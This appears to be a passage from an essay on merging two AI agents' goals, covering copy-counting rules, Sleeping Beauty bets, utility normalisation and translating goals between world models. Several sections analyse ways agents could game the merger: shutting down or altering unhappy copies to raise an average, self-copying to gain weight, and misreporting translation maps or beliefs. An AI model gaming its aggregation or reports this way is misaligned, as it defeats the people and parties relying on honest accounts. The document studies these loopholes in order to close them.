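The total is highest in the last world, where every copy is poorly off. The average and the best-off rule both rank the first world highest but order the second and third differently. The merged agent can also exploit the average by shutting down the nine worst-off copies in the third world, which raises it from 0.18 to 0.9. B can close this loophole by averaging over every copy that has ever run and counting stopped copies as 0, so that the shutdowns would lower the score to 0.09.

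The survivor rule treats all four worlds as equally good, but it affects how the merged agent handles risk. Suppose two copies share a machine that has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Moving one copy to a second machine with the same, independent chance of failing raises the probability that at least one survives from 0.9 to 0.99, but leaves the expected number of survivors at 1.8. B would pay for the second machine under the survivor rule, but not if it cared only about the expected number of survivors.

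B must also decide whether identical copies count separately. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai imagines that humanity lives in a simulation, with 100 identical copies running in step on separate servers. The organisation that maintains the servers is nearly out of money and could shut down all but one. That would destroy 99 per cent of the total value if identical copies add up, and none of it if they don't. If the alternative is a gamble that keeps all 100 running with probability 0.02 and otherwise ends them all, someone who counts every copy would gamble, since the expected number of copies is 2, against 1 from the shutdown. Someone who counts identical copies once would choose the shutdown, because the gamble's expected value is then only 0.02. Copies working on different tasks soon stop being identical, so B would also have to say how much two copies must differ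 to count separately.

### What each kind of copy would pay for a bet

The counting rule can also change which bets a copy should accept. Armstrong shows this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin on Sunday and then put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday. They never tell her what day it is. In a variant closer to copying, Beauty does not exist at the start, and a machine creates one copy of her after heads or two copies in identical rooms after tails.

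Philosophers disagree about what probability Beauty should give to heads when she wakes. "Halfers" answer ½, because she has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer ⅓, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of the awakenings would follow heads. Armstrong leaves this dispute aside and asks what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide the most she should pay for it.

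The answer depends on what she cares about. Suppose first that she is a total altruist, who adds up everyone's welfare, and that a pound always adds the same amount of welfare. On Sunday she considers a policy of buying at price x. After tails, two awakenings each gain 1 − x. After heads, one awakening loses x. The expected change in the total is

½·2·(1 − x) + ½·(−x) = 1 − (3/2)·x.

This is positive if x is below ⅔, so she should pay up to about 67 pence. A Beauty devoted to a cause, such as making paperclips, has the same limit, because all the winnings go to the same cause whichever awakening she wins them in.

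An average altruist who cares only about the copies gets a different result. After tails, each of the two gains 1 − x, so the average gain is also 1 − x. The expected change in the average is

½·(1 − x) + ½·(−x) = ½ − x.

The average altruist should pay no more than 50 pence. At 60 pence, the total altruist buys because she expects to gain 10 pence, while the average altruist refuses because she expects to lose 10 pence. Both use the same probability for the coin, so they disagree only because the total altruist also counts the second winner. The best-off rule also gives a limit of 50 pence here, since all the copies in a given world do equally well.

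Armstrong assumes that Beauty can commit on Sunday to a policy for her later awakenings. In the variant with no Sunday, he adds the principle that a problem's history is irrelevant if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. Under this principle, the copies should act as an earlier Beauty would have wanted.

The most an average altruist will pay also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she cares about n other individuals who can't buy tickets, Armstrong's comparison of gains and losses puts her limit at 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n) pounds. This is 50 pence with no others, about 65 pence with ten, and close to 67 pence with very many. So an average over B's lineage is a different goal from an average over everyone.

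Averaging can also make an agent seem to fear its own growth. In another of Armstrong's cases, events X and Y are independent and equally likely. X would ensure humanity's survival and so a larger population. An average altruist prefers a ticket that pays £1 on Y to one that pays £1 on X, because a pound raises the average less in a larger population. If each event has probability ½ and the population is 100 with X and 10 without it, the first ticket is worth 0.0275 and the second 0.005. Armstrong calls this a quirk of the average altruist's preferences rather than evidence that doom is likely. B's lineage would have the same quirk if B chose the average, and the merged agent might put resources into projects that pay off only if the lineage stays small.

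### Two kinds of selfish copy

A selfish Beauty doesn't care about any other copy, but Armstrong finds that this description fits two different goals. To distinguish them, he calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist after tails, but only one exists after heads, and it is equally likely to be either of them.

If Sleeping Beauty is physically selfish, she cares about one particular individual, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth 0 to her whatever Snow White pays. If she is psychologically selfish, she still ignores Snow White after tails, but after heads she cares about whichever of them exists, because that individual has the same psychology.

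| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | ¼ | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | ¼ | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | ½ | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The physically selfish copy expects ½ − ¾·x, so it pays up to ⅔. The psychologically selfish copy expects ½ − x, so it pays up to ½. Since selfish copies have different goals, one can't simply commit the other. Armstrong therefore needs another principle here, that copies should decide alike in any two problems that offer the same possible joint decisions with the same payoffs.

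If a copy replaces "I" with a pointer to one process, it gets the physical reading. If it instead uses a description that would fit any of the copies, and applies it only where a single copy exists, it comes closer to the psychological reading. Armstrong thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

B can't work out A's counting rule just by watching what A's copies pay, because different kinds of agent could have the same payment limit. A total altruist, a physically selfish copy and a copy that cares only about paperclips could all pay up to ⅔, but they would want very different things from a merger.

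Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, reaches the total altruist's answer by a different argument. He considers bets whose payoffs add up across awakenings and in which no choice affects later awakenings. He proves that a thirder who considers only what her present choice causes will always maximise the expected total payoff, whereas a halfer sometimes won't. He doesn't think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe.

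When the total payoff isn't the sum of separate payoffs for each choice, someone with the right beliefs can still do badly. In one of Conitzer's games there is no coin, and Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payoff from $200 to $300. If both are Right, pressing Right raises her payoff from nothing to $100. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have given her $200. A merged agent that chooses for all three copies at once can avoid this, but copies that act separately need some way to coordinate.

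Armstrong proposes anthropic decision theory, which extends his results to agents that aren't identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly make, such as "we will both decide the same way". A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would also accept it, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

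Suppose two cause-devoted copies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing the ticket at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because they like its colour. They can still rely on deciding alike if the price is below ⅔ of a pound, or more than 5 pence above that. At prices in between, they might decide differently even if both believe they will decide alike. Agents that differ can also disagree about who should get most of the gains, and Armstrong says that his theory is incomplete without an agreed way to divide the gains. A merger divides them by fixing weights, but those weights mean little until the agents put their goals on a common scale.

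### Keeping a large lineage from swamping the sum

If B chooses the total, its goal can outweigh A's, just as the sum over A's ten processes outweighed B's goal earlier, because the total can grow as long as there is room for more copies. The average, best-off and survivor rules avoid this problem because their scores can't exceed 1.

B could make its function level off, for example by scoring n copies as 1 − (½)ⁿ, but this would change what B wants. An agent that values copies in proportion to their number is indifferent between ten copies for certain and an even chance of twenty or none. The new function scores the certain ten at about 0.999 and the gamble at about 0.5.

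Range normalisation avoids this by changing only the unit and zero point, so that each agent's worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, as in the first example with A and B. Adding the results with equal weights is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, prove that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had shown that no method of combining individual rankings can meet all the original conditions, though they seem reasonable. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes the group's ranking of two options depend only on how each individual ranks those two. The main change Dhillon and Mertens make is to let the group's ranking respond to the strength of individuals' preferences.

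*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example that makes this change seem reasonable. One agent scores three options 1, 0 and α, and another scores them 0, 1 and α, where α is between 0 and 1. Arrow's condition requires the group to rank the three options the same way for every α. But the third option nearly satisfies both agents when α is close to 1 and satisfies neither when α is close to 0.

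Range normalisation makes the value of each copy depend on how many copies are possible. If the lineage can have at most M copies, and B values them in proportion to their number, then n copies score n/M. One more copy adds 0.1 if M is 10, but only 0.001 if M is 1,000. Suppose the merged agent can either run one more copy of B or give A an upgrade that raises A's score by 0.05. With equal weights, it runs the copy if M is 10 and upgrades A if M is 1,000, even though the two options are the same in both cases. A would therefore want the agreement to be based on a high estimate of M, and B would want a low one.

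Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. They assume that the group's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, respect unanimity and don't depend on which individual has which preferences. They then prove that the group can't also meet two further conditions:

- its ranking of the available options doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about unavailable ones;
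- removing an option from the menu, the set of available options, doesn't change its ranking of the rest.

They argue against the first condition with an example from the economist David Pearce. Option x would give four children 1,001 toys each. Option y would give them 1,000 each and cure a fifth child's fatal illness. If we know only how each child ranks x and y, x wins by four votes to one. To see how little the four would lose under y, we have to compare that loss with something else, such as their own deaths, even if nobody is proposing to let them die. They argue against the second condition with Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were another.

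Peitler and Schlag weaken one condition at a time. An option may affect the ranking of the others only if it isn't "comparable" to them. An option is comparable to the others if each individual is indifferent between it and some lottery over them. An option with 1,000 copies isn't comparable to options with ten or fewer, because B prefers it to every lottery over them. If the group's ranking may depend on the menu, the only rule that meets the conditions scales each individual's utilities from 0 to 1 over the menu and adds them. If the ranking may instead depend on preferences about unavailable options, the only such rule scales the utilities over every option possible in the setting. The proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n individuals, which is eight for A and B.

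Suppose there is room for ten copies of B this year and 1,000 next year. An agent that rescales utilities to each new menu would choose another copy of B this year and the upgrade for A next year. It would have no fixed utility function, so Harsanyi's theorem wouldn't describe it. An agent that scales over everything possible would choose the upgrade in both years. Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling over the menu for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve, and over everything possible for policymakers, whose successive decisions should be consistent. A merger involves a bargain and then a long series of decisions, so A and B could set the scale using the outcomes available when they bargain, and then keep it fixed.

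In the bargaining version of their rule, Peitler and Schlag exclude outcomes that some party likes less than having no deal. Suppose B could run 100 copies with no deal and up to 400 in a deal that left A no worse off. B could reach 1,000 only by taking machines that A would refuse to give up. B's scale then runs from 100 to 400, and each extra copy is worth 1/300 of that range.

None of this works if B always prefers more copies and nothing limits their number, because B then has no best outcome to score as 1. When there are infinitely many options, Peitler and Schlag apply their conditions only if each individual has a best and a worst option. B must therefore name a limit that A accepts, such as the number of copies that all the machines in the agreement could run.

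### Copying to gain weight

Normalisation limits the weight a goal gets each time it is counted, but A can try to have its goal counted several times. Suppose the merger gives equal weight to every running agent. If A makes nine copies before the merger and they all share its goal, the merged agent maximises 10·U_A + U_B, which gives U_A 10/11 of the total weight instead of ½. In the earlier example with 100 units of computing power, the merged agent split them evenly unless A's weight was more than three times B's, so three extra copies would have been enough to get A everything.

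This works only if the copies share one goal. If each wants its own process to survive, they compete with one another as well as with B, although they can still outweigh B on anything they all want.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe the same effect on a larger scale. People can copy software quickly wherever they have hardware to run it, so digital minds could multiply in a fraction of a human lifetime as much as humans would in centuries. Their collective claim on resources would grow with their numbers. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that Shulman and Bostrom appear to conflate one individual outweighing others with many individuals collectively outweighing them. The rule gives no single copy of A more weight than B, so B's complaint is that A decided how many copies there would be.

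In the post *Ideas wanted*, Armstrong asks what would become of "one person, one vote" in a world of "ems", human minds that run as software. A commenter argues that giving each running copy a vote would force governments to restrict copying. The commenter predicts that this would lead to either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld of copies that the government brutally represses.

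If each copy gets a vote, A and B would race to make copies. Suppose A has 60 units of computing power, B has 40, and each copy needs one unit. If both fill their machines with copies, A's lineage has 60 votes and B's has 40. They could get the same split by giving A 60 per cent of the weight from the start, and then use the machines for something else.

The table shows A's share of the weight under three rules. In the last column, A makes no copies but writes a new program that has the same goal and isn't descended from A.

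| Weights | A and B only | A makes nine copies | A writes one unrelated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per running agent | ½ | 10/11 | ⅔ |
| One per lineage | ½ | ½ | ⅔ |
| By resources held at a fixed date | ⅗ | ⅗ | ⅗ |

Assigning weights per lineage stops an agent from gaining weight by copying itself, but not by creating unrelated programs that count as new lineages. A and B can prevent this by counting only the lineages that existed on some past date. They must also decide how to divide a lineage's weight if its members come to want different things. If they divide it equally, each new copy reduces the other members' shares, so those members have a reason to object to more copying. A lineage of a thousand long-established agents might also refuse to join if it gets the same weight as a single program.

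If the weights depend on the resources each agent held on a certain date, that date should already have passed when the agents start to negotiate. Otherwise A could borrow machines the day before to raise its weight. The rule also favours whichever agent was richer on that date, regardless of how it got its resources.

Shulman and Bostrom compare equal weights with weights based on bargaining power. If a method gives agents an equal say based only on the structure of their preferences, a thermostat might count as much as a complex mind. Powerful agents who would do well without a deal may also reject equal weights. Weights based on bargaining power avoid that problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think they come "perilously close" to the view that might makes right. Such weights also give no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. A and B can both walk away,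 so they need a deal that both will accept, which favours weights that take resources into account.

Such weights are compatible with range normalisation. In Brandl's version of the theorem, which covers three or more agents whose beliefs may differ, equal weights come from the requirement to treat all agents symmetrically. Without that requirement, each agent's normalised utility can have its own positive weight.

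Whichever date is fixed, copies that start after it have no weight of their own. Their welfare can still matter, because B's goal is about all its copies. But if every new copy also got a weight for the goal "B's lineage prospers", the lineage's welfare would enter the sum once for each new copy.

### When a changed copy stops counting

Under a rule based on descent, every descendant of B always counts as a copy, even one that deletes B's memories, adopts a new goal and starts making paperclips. Shulman and Bostrom remark that even an exact or nearly exact copy might be either a new person or another instance of the original, so there is no obvious place for B to draw the line.

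B could instead require some degree of resemblance. Suppose each copy keeps 95 per cent of the features of the one before it. The fourteenth copy then keeps only about 49 per cent of B's original features. It would pass a test that compares each copy with its parent, but fail one that requires half of the original's features. Parfit's distinction between overlapping chains and direct links raises the same choice for survival. Comparison with the original makes more sense if B values its copies because they share its projects, but resemblance from each copy to the next may be enough if B cares about them as parents care about their descendants.

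A cut-off also gives the merged agent a way to raise its score without helping anyone. Under the average rule, it could alter unhappy copies until they no longer counted. Under the total rule, it could produce many programs that took little compute to run and barely met the cut-off. Counting copies by degree, so that one with 60 per cent of B's features counts as 0.6 of a copy, removes the sudden drop at the cut-off. But altering an unhappy copy would still raise the average, because that copy would count for less. B can prevent this by specifying that a copy continues to count as much as it did before any change the merged agent makes to it.

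B should also exclude the merged agent from the lineage. If the merged agent inherits much of B's code and memory, it may resemble B closely enough to count as a copy. Under the best-off rule, it could then satisfy B's goal by looking after only itself, just as it could if it inherited "my copies prosper" word for word.

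## Giving two world models one set of outcomes

B states its rules for counting copies in terms of its own world model. An agent's world model is the set of states and laws it uses to describe the world and express its goal. If A uses a different model, the two agents have to build the single set of outcomes that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

### Pairing the states

Suppose the merged agent will control two machines, 3 and 4, and each can run one process. A cares about where it runs. It scores running on machine 3 at 1, because that machine is faster, and running on machine 4 at 0.7. It scores not running at 0. B cares about how many copies it has, and scores two copies at 1, one at 0.6 and none at 0.

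The agents list the states that each goal distinguishes, three for A and three for B. They then pair each of A's states with each of B's and drop the pairs whose states can't occur together. Two of the nine pairs are impossible because A can't run while B's copies occupy both machines. The other seven are the shared outcomes.

To score a shared outcome w, each agent needs a translation map, a rule that assigns to each state of one world model a state, or a probability distribution over states, of another. A's map, f_A, takes each pair to the state from A's list, and B's map, f_B, takes it to the state from B's. The merged utility function is

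W(w) = w_A·U_A(f_A(w)) + w_B·U_B(f_B(w)).

With equal weights, the merged scores are as follows.

| | Two copies of B | One copy of B | No copies of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on machine 3 | impossible | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A on machine 4 | impossible | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| A not running | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The merged agent runs A on machine 3 and a copy of B on machine 4.

This set of pairs is the common refinement of the two lists, meaning it keeps every distinction that either goal uses and adds no others. With a coarser set, the agents would lose part of a goal. If they used only B's three states, for example, "one copy of B" would cover outcomes that A scores at 1, 0.7 and 0, and a single number could match at most one of them. If they used the average, about 0.57, the merged agent would still choose to run one copy of B. But it would have no reason to run A on the other machine, because running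 A and leaving the machine empty would count as the same outcome.

A finer set doesn't do this damage. If the agents also recorded the colour of each machine, they would have more outcomes to list, but the scores wouldn't change. Oesterheld's histories of a cellular automaton form an extremely fine set. To use them, A would still have to specify which patterns of cells count as "A runs on machine 3", which is as hard as writing a translation map. Sharing such a set also doesn't put the goals on a common scale, a problem Oesterheld leaves open.

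Sometimes a shared outcome doesn't determine A's state. A can then use its expected score,

Σ P(a | w)·U_A(a),

where P(a | w) is the probability that A's model is in state a if outcome w occurs. If w says only that A is running somewhere, and there is a 0.8 chance that it is on machine 3, A's expected score is 0.8·1 + 0.2·0.7 = 0.94. This is safe only if the merged agent can't affect the location. If it can, the outcomes should specify the machine, because otherwise the merged agent gets 0.94 wherever it puts A.

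### Finding a map by comparing predictions

A and B could pair their states easily because they agreed on which ones matched. If their models have less in common, they need a method for finding the map. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes an early method, for a single agent that replaces its world model. In the paper's example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal.

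Defining the goal over the agent's perceptions would avoid the problem, since the range of possible perceptions stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. Any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

His own method applies to finite state models, which have a finite list of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model enters a new state whose probability depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then gets a sensor reading whose probability depends on the new state. The old and new models must have the same possible actions and readings.

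De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The map runs from new to old because the agent already has scores for the old states. A new state's score is then the average of the old scores, weighted by the probabilities φ assigns for that new state.

He wants φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on how anyone labels their states. If the two models are nearly identical in structure, φ should come close to matching each state with its counterpart. He therefore searches for φ together with a map in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. The two maps are good if each model can simulate the other. To test this for one action:

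1. Take a state of the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of the action.
3. Translate that prediction back into the new model with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare the result with the new model's own prediction.

He repeats the test for every state and action, and in the opposite direction. He also checks that a translated state leads to similar sensor readings. To measure each mismatch he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution p and an approximation q is

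Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x)).

This is 0 when the distributions are the same and grows as q becomes a worse approximation. The method selects the φ and φ⁻¹ with the lowest total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started with random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. Different runs got stuck on different maps, so he kept the best map from ten runs. The table shows this map with rounded probabilities, the scores it gives under de Blanc's goal, and the scores it would give if the agent valued the four old squares at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

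| New square | Old square under φ | Score for "stand at the right end" | Score for "the further right the better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with probability ½ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent still walks to the right end, as de Blanc thinks it should. He remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the ends, and roughly for the two inner squares of the old corridor, which map back to themselves with probability about 0.85. But the middle square of the new corridor has no counterpart in the old one, and maps back to itself with probability only 0.276.

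De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if a model is continuous. He also suspects that we may not need to distinguish uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the world's state within a model. An agent could instead have one large model with scores for only some of its states, and would have to generalise from those to the rest.

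Colthurst (2013) has two objections. The minor one is that the agent shouldn't have to construct a map, because the evidence that leads it to change models will usually suggest one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. His main objection is that the translated scores may not be what the agent wants. Suppose an agent gives ten positions on a line scores from 0 to 9, then finds there are really 100 positions, ten for each old one. If the map rounds down, positions 90 to 99 all score 9, and the scores rise in steps. Colthurst thinks the agent would want them to rise smoothly.

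A commenter replied that de Blanc's map assigns probabilities, so the scores don't have to jump. The corridor example partly supports this. In the last column of the table, the middle square's score is halfway between its neighbours' scores, but the gaps between scores are twice as large at the ends as in the middle. An agent that only wanted to be further right might have expected equal gaps.

A staircase-shaped score matters more in a merger than for a single agent. If A's score is 9 everywhere from 90 to 99 and B even slightly prefers lower positions, the merged agent will stop at 90. A may find that it would have preferred 99, but the merged agent has no reason to go there because A's score is the same at both positions.

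Colthurst would choose new scores whose average over each group of ten equals the old score. To decide among the possibilities, he would use "meta-preferences", such as a preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple functions. He stresses that these meta-preferences won't all come from mathematics. For example, if an agent is averse to risk with one resource and then discovers another, its old goal doesn't determine how much risk to take with the new one.

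### From one agent to two

We can apply de Blanc's method to a merger by treating A's model as the old one and B's as the new one. But B's model isn't a correction of A's, and the merged agent has to keep both goals. Suppose A's model of the corridor has four squares, B's has five, and B wants to stand on the middle square. If they merged on A's four squares, B's goal would get its highest score, 0.283, on A's third square and 0.27 on the second, so B would lose most of what it wanted. They should use B's five squares as the shared outcomes and use φ to score A's goal on them. If each model makes distinctions that the other lacks, the shared outcomes should be pairs of states, one from each model, with probabilities from the maps wherever one state doesn't determine the other.

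De Blanc also assumes the two models have the same actions and sensors, but A and B may have different ones. Under Dai's plan, both agents transfer their physical assets to the new AI, so they could first extend both models to cover everything the new AI will be able to do and observe.

A more serious limitation is that the method compares only predictions. Suppose processes 7 and 12 run on identical machines and behave exactly the same way. A map that swaps them gets the same total divergence as one that doesn't, but A wants process 7 to survive. A therefore has to add facts that distinguish the two, such as their histories, before anyone searches for a map.

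A would also like to know in advance whether B's model will have a counterpart for a concept in A's goal, since no map can carry over a concept that has none. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition that guarantees a counterpart. In its setup, two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations.

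Each agent's latent must account for the whole connection between the two parts, so that once we know its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. A latent is "natural" if we can also work out its value from either part alone. For example, in a gas that has settled to a uniform temperature, measuring either of two well-separated regions gives a very good estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion in one region gives almost no information about the motion in the other, so temperature is approximately a natural latent.

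Wentworth and Lorell prove that if A's latent is natural, the value of B's latent always determines the value of A's. Each part alone reveals A's latent, so A's latent is information the parts share, and B's latent has to account for everything they share. The condition is also necessary. B could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent, because either accounts for the connection between them. A's latent therefore follows from whatever B uses only if it follows from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

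The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side comes up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first answer.

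This offers some hope for de Blanc's agent, whose new model has no atoms. If the new model explains why separate regions of the gas resemble each other, it must contain something that determines the temperature, at least approximately. The agent still has to identify it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents trying to communicate likewise need to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

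### When the choice depends on the map

Suppose A's model has only two states for its machine, "running", which A scores at 1, and "stopped", which A scores at 0. A has never run without its memory, so it has never had to decide whether a process without that memory would count as "running". B's model has three states. B gives a score of 0.6 if no process is running, 0 if a process is running with A's memory, and 0.9 if one is running without it. B might want a program on that machine to do useful work but need the storage that A's memory takes up. The outcome B scores at 1 isn't available here.

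The agents can use B's three states as the shared outcomes. They agree that A has stopped if there is no process, and that A is running if there is a process with A's memory. They haven't settled how to classify a process without that memory, which counts as "running" on the broad map and "stopped" on the narrow map. With equal weights, the results are as follows.

| Outcome | B's score | A's score, broad map | A's score, narrow map | Merged, broad map | Merged, narrow map |
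|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No process | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Process with A's memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Process without A's memory | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The merged agent erases A's memory under the broad map and keeps it under the narrow one. Under the broad map, it would erase the memory at any positive weights, because A's goal scores both kinds of process at 1 and B prefers the one without the memory. Under the narrow map, the merged agent keeps the memory if A has more than about 47 per cent of the weight.

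More evidence about the machine wouldn't settle which map is right, because A and B may agree about what each process does, how much power it uses and what it remembers. De Blanc's method would choose the map that better preserves predictions, so its choice would depend on what the sensors record. If they record only power use and network traffic, a process without A's memory may look the same as one with it, which favours the broad map. If they also record answers to questions about A's past, the two processes look different.

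Wentworth and Lorell's theorem could even guarantee a translation for the wrong concept. Suppose that any running process raises both power use and network traffic, and that these are otherwise unrelated. Either one then shows whether a process is running, so a model that explains why they rise together must include whether a process is running. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for the broad sense of "running", but not for the narrow sense, which might be the only one A cares about.

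A may be unsure which map fits its goal. If A assigns probability q to the broad map being right, a process without the memory has an expected score of q, and the merged score is ½·q + 0.45. This exceeds 0.5 when q is above 0.1, so the merged agent erases the memory unless A is at least 90 per cent sure that a process without it wouldn't count.

If A's uncertainty is about a fact, such as whether the new process can rebuild the lost memories from logs, the merged agent should consider investigating before it erases anything. If A hasn't decided what it wants, investigating won't help, but A can use lotteries to score the third outcome directly and put that score in place of q in the formula. This will be easier if A has already chosen a criterion of survival. For example, it might score the outcome 1 if it identifies with its running process, or 0 if it identifies with its memories.

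### Scoring policies instead of outcomes

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* describes a way to avoid pairing states. Each party keeps its own model of the environment, with its own states. The models need to share only the actions the jointly built machine can take, the observations it can receive and the number of time steps. A can then use its own model to work out how much it expects from any policy, and B can do the same with its model. The machine follows the policy π that maximises

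w_A·E_A[U_A; π] + w_B·E_B[U_B; π],

where E_A is the expected value according to A's model and E_B is the expected value according to B's. So the two agents score a shared set of policies, and they never need a shared set of outcomes.

We can picture this as one large model that contains all of A's states and all of B's, each labelled A or B. At the start, a flip of an imaginary coin, weighted by w_A and w_B, determines whether A's model or B's governs the environment. If each model has 1,000 states, the large one has 2,000, whereas a model built from pairs of states, one from each model, could have up to a million.

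If the parties make different predictions, however, the machine can't keep their weights fixed as it learns. In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Instead of an even split, both prefer a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, because each then expects 0.9·30 = 27 rather than 20. If they start with equal weights, the weights after a red reading are 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. The weights of A and B stay fixed as long as the two agree on the probability of every observation, even if they describe the hidden states of the world in entirely different terms.

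The question about A's memory remains under this approach. To evaluate a policy that erases the memory, A's model needs q, the probability that A is "running" if the machine observes a process without that memory. So each agent in effect writes its own translation map as part of its beliefs about its own model, and the other agent has no influence over it. The paper lists honesty as an open problem because parties might misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them.

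### Who chooses the map

In the memory example, B would choose the broad map because B scores the resulting outcome at 0.9, compared with 0 under the narrow map. If A cares about its memory, A would choose the narrow map.

A has the better claim to decide what "running" means in its own goal, because the merger is supposed to serve what A wants, and a map written by B could give a large weight to a goal A never had. But if B has to accept whatever map A writes, A can exaggerate. In the first example with 100 units of computing power, a merged agent with equal weights chose an even split. If A now claims that it counts as running only when it has all 100 units, the split's merged score falls from 0.7 to 0.3, while giving everything to either side still scores 0.5. Whichever side has even slightly more than half the weight will then receive all 100 units, so the lie could leave A with nothing.

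B can check A's map against A's past choices. If A has repeatedly spent resources to back up its memory before a restart, the narrow map is plausible. If A has often restarted from a blank state when that used fewer resources, B has reason to doubt it. Past choices won't cover every case, since a merger may offer options that neither agent has faced.

The agents should therefore negotiate the maps together with the weights, and judge each package by its likely effects on their original goals. A would be mistaken to bargain hard for 90 per cent of the weight and let B draft the map, because under the broad map the merged agent would still erase its memory. B has a similar reason to examine A's map before agreeing to any weights.

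Discussing the map can also reveal an option that neither model includes. Suppose the merged agent could run a process without A's memory but keep the memory compressed on a disk, ready for a later restart. A might score this at 0.7, and B, which loses a little storage, at 0.8. The merged score is 0.75, higher than any in the table under the narrow map. To consider this option, the agents need a shared set of outcomes that is finer than either model and distinguishes an archived memory from an erased one. They also need A's new score. If the merged agent scored every running process at 1 for A, it would give the archive ½·1 + ½·0.8 = 0.9 and erasure 0.95, so it would still erase the memory.

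The merged agent may later adopt a new world model, when A and B are no longer there to negotiate. De Blanc suggests that before switching an agent on, programmers could define its goal in one model they understand and specify a procedure for translating it into every model the agent might adopt. A and B could agree on such a procedure as part of the merger. The procedure should choose maps by how well they preserve predictions, not by the scores they produce. If the merged agent could pick the highest-scoring map, it would choose one on which A is "running" in every state. A and B should also attach a list of cases they have already scored, including the process without A's memory, and require every new map to reproduce those scores.

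## When a goal uses a concept the other model lacks

A list of scored cases is little help if A's central concept has no counterpart in the new model. Suppose A looks after people, describes each person as a body with a soul, and has the goal that souls flourish. B's model has bodies, brains and programs but no souls. It predicts people's behavior better than A's model does, so A adopts it. De Blanc's search for a translation map would still return whichever map best preserves predictions, but that map might not preserve what A cared about.

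In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Dai describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its model consists of everyday objects with shapes and colours, and its utility function takes a list of such objects as input. A prankster replaces the model with modern particle physics. The utility function can't read the new input, and the robot crashes. Dai thinks people face a similar crisis. Our everyday models treat ourselves, other people and inert matter as basic, and treat pain as a label attached to a person, but physics has no such labels.

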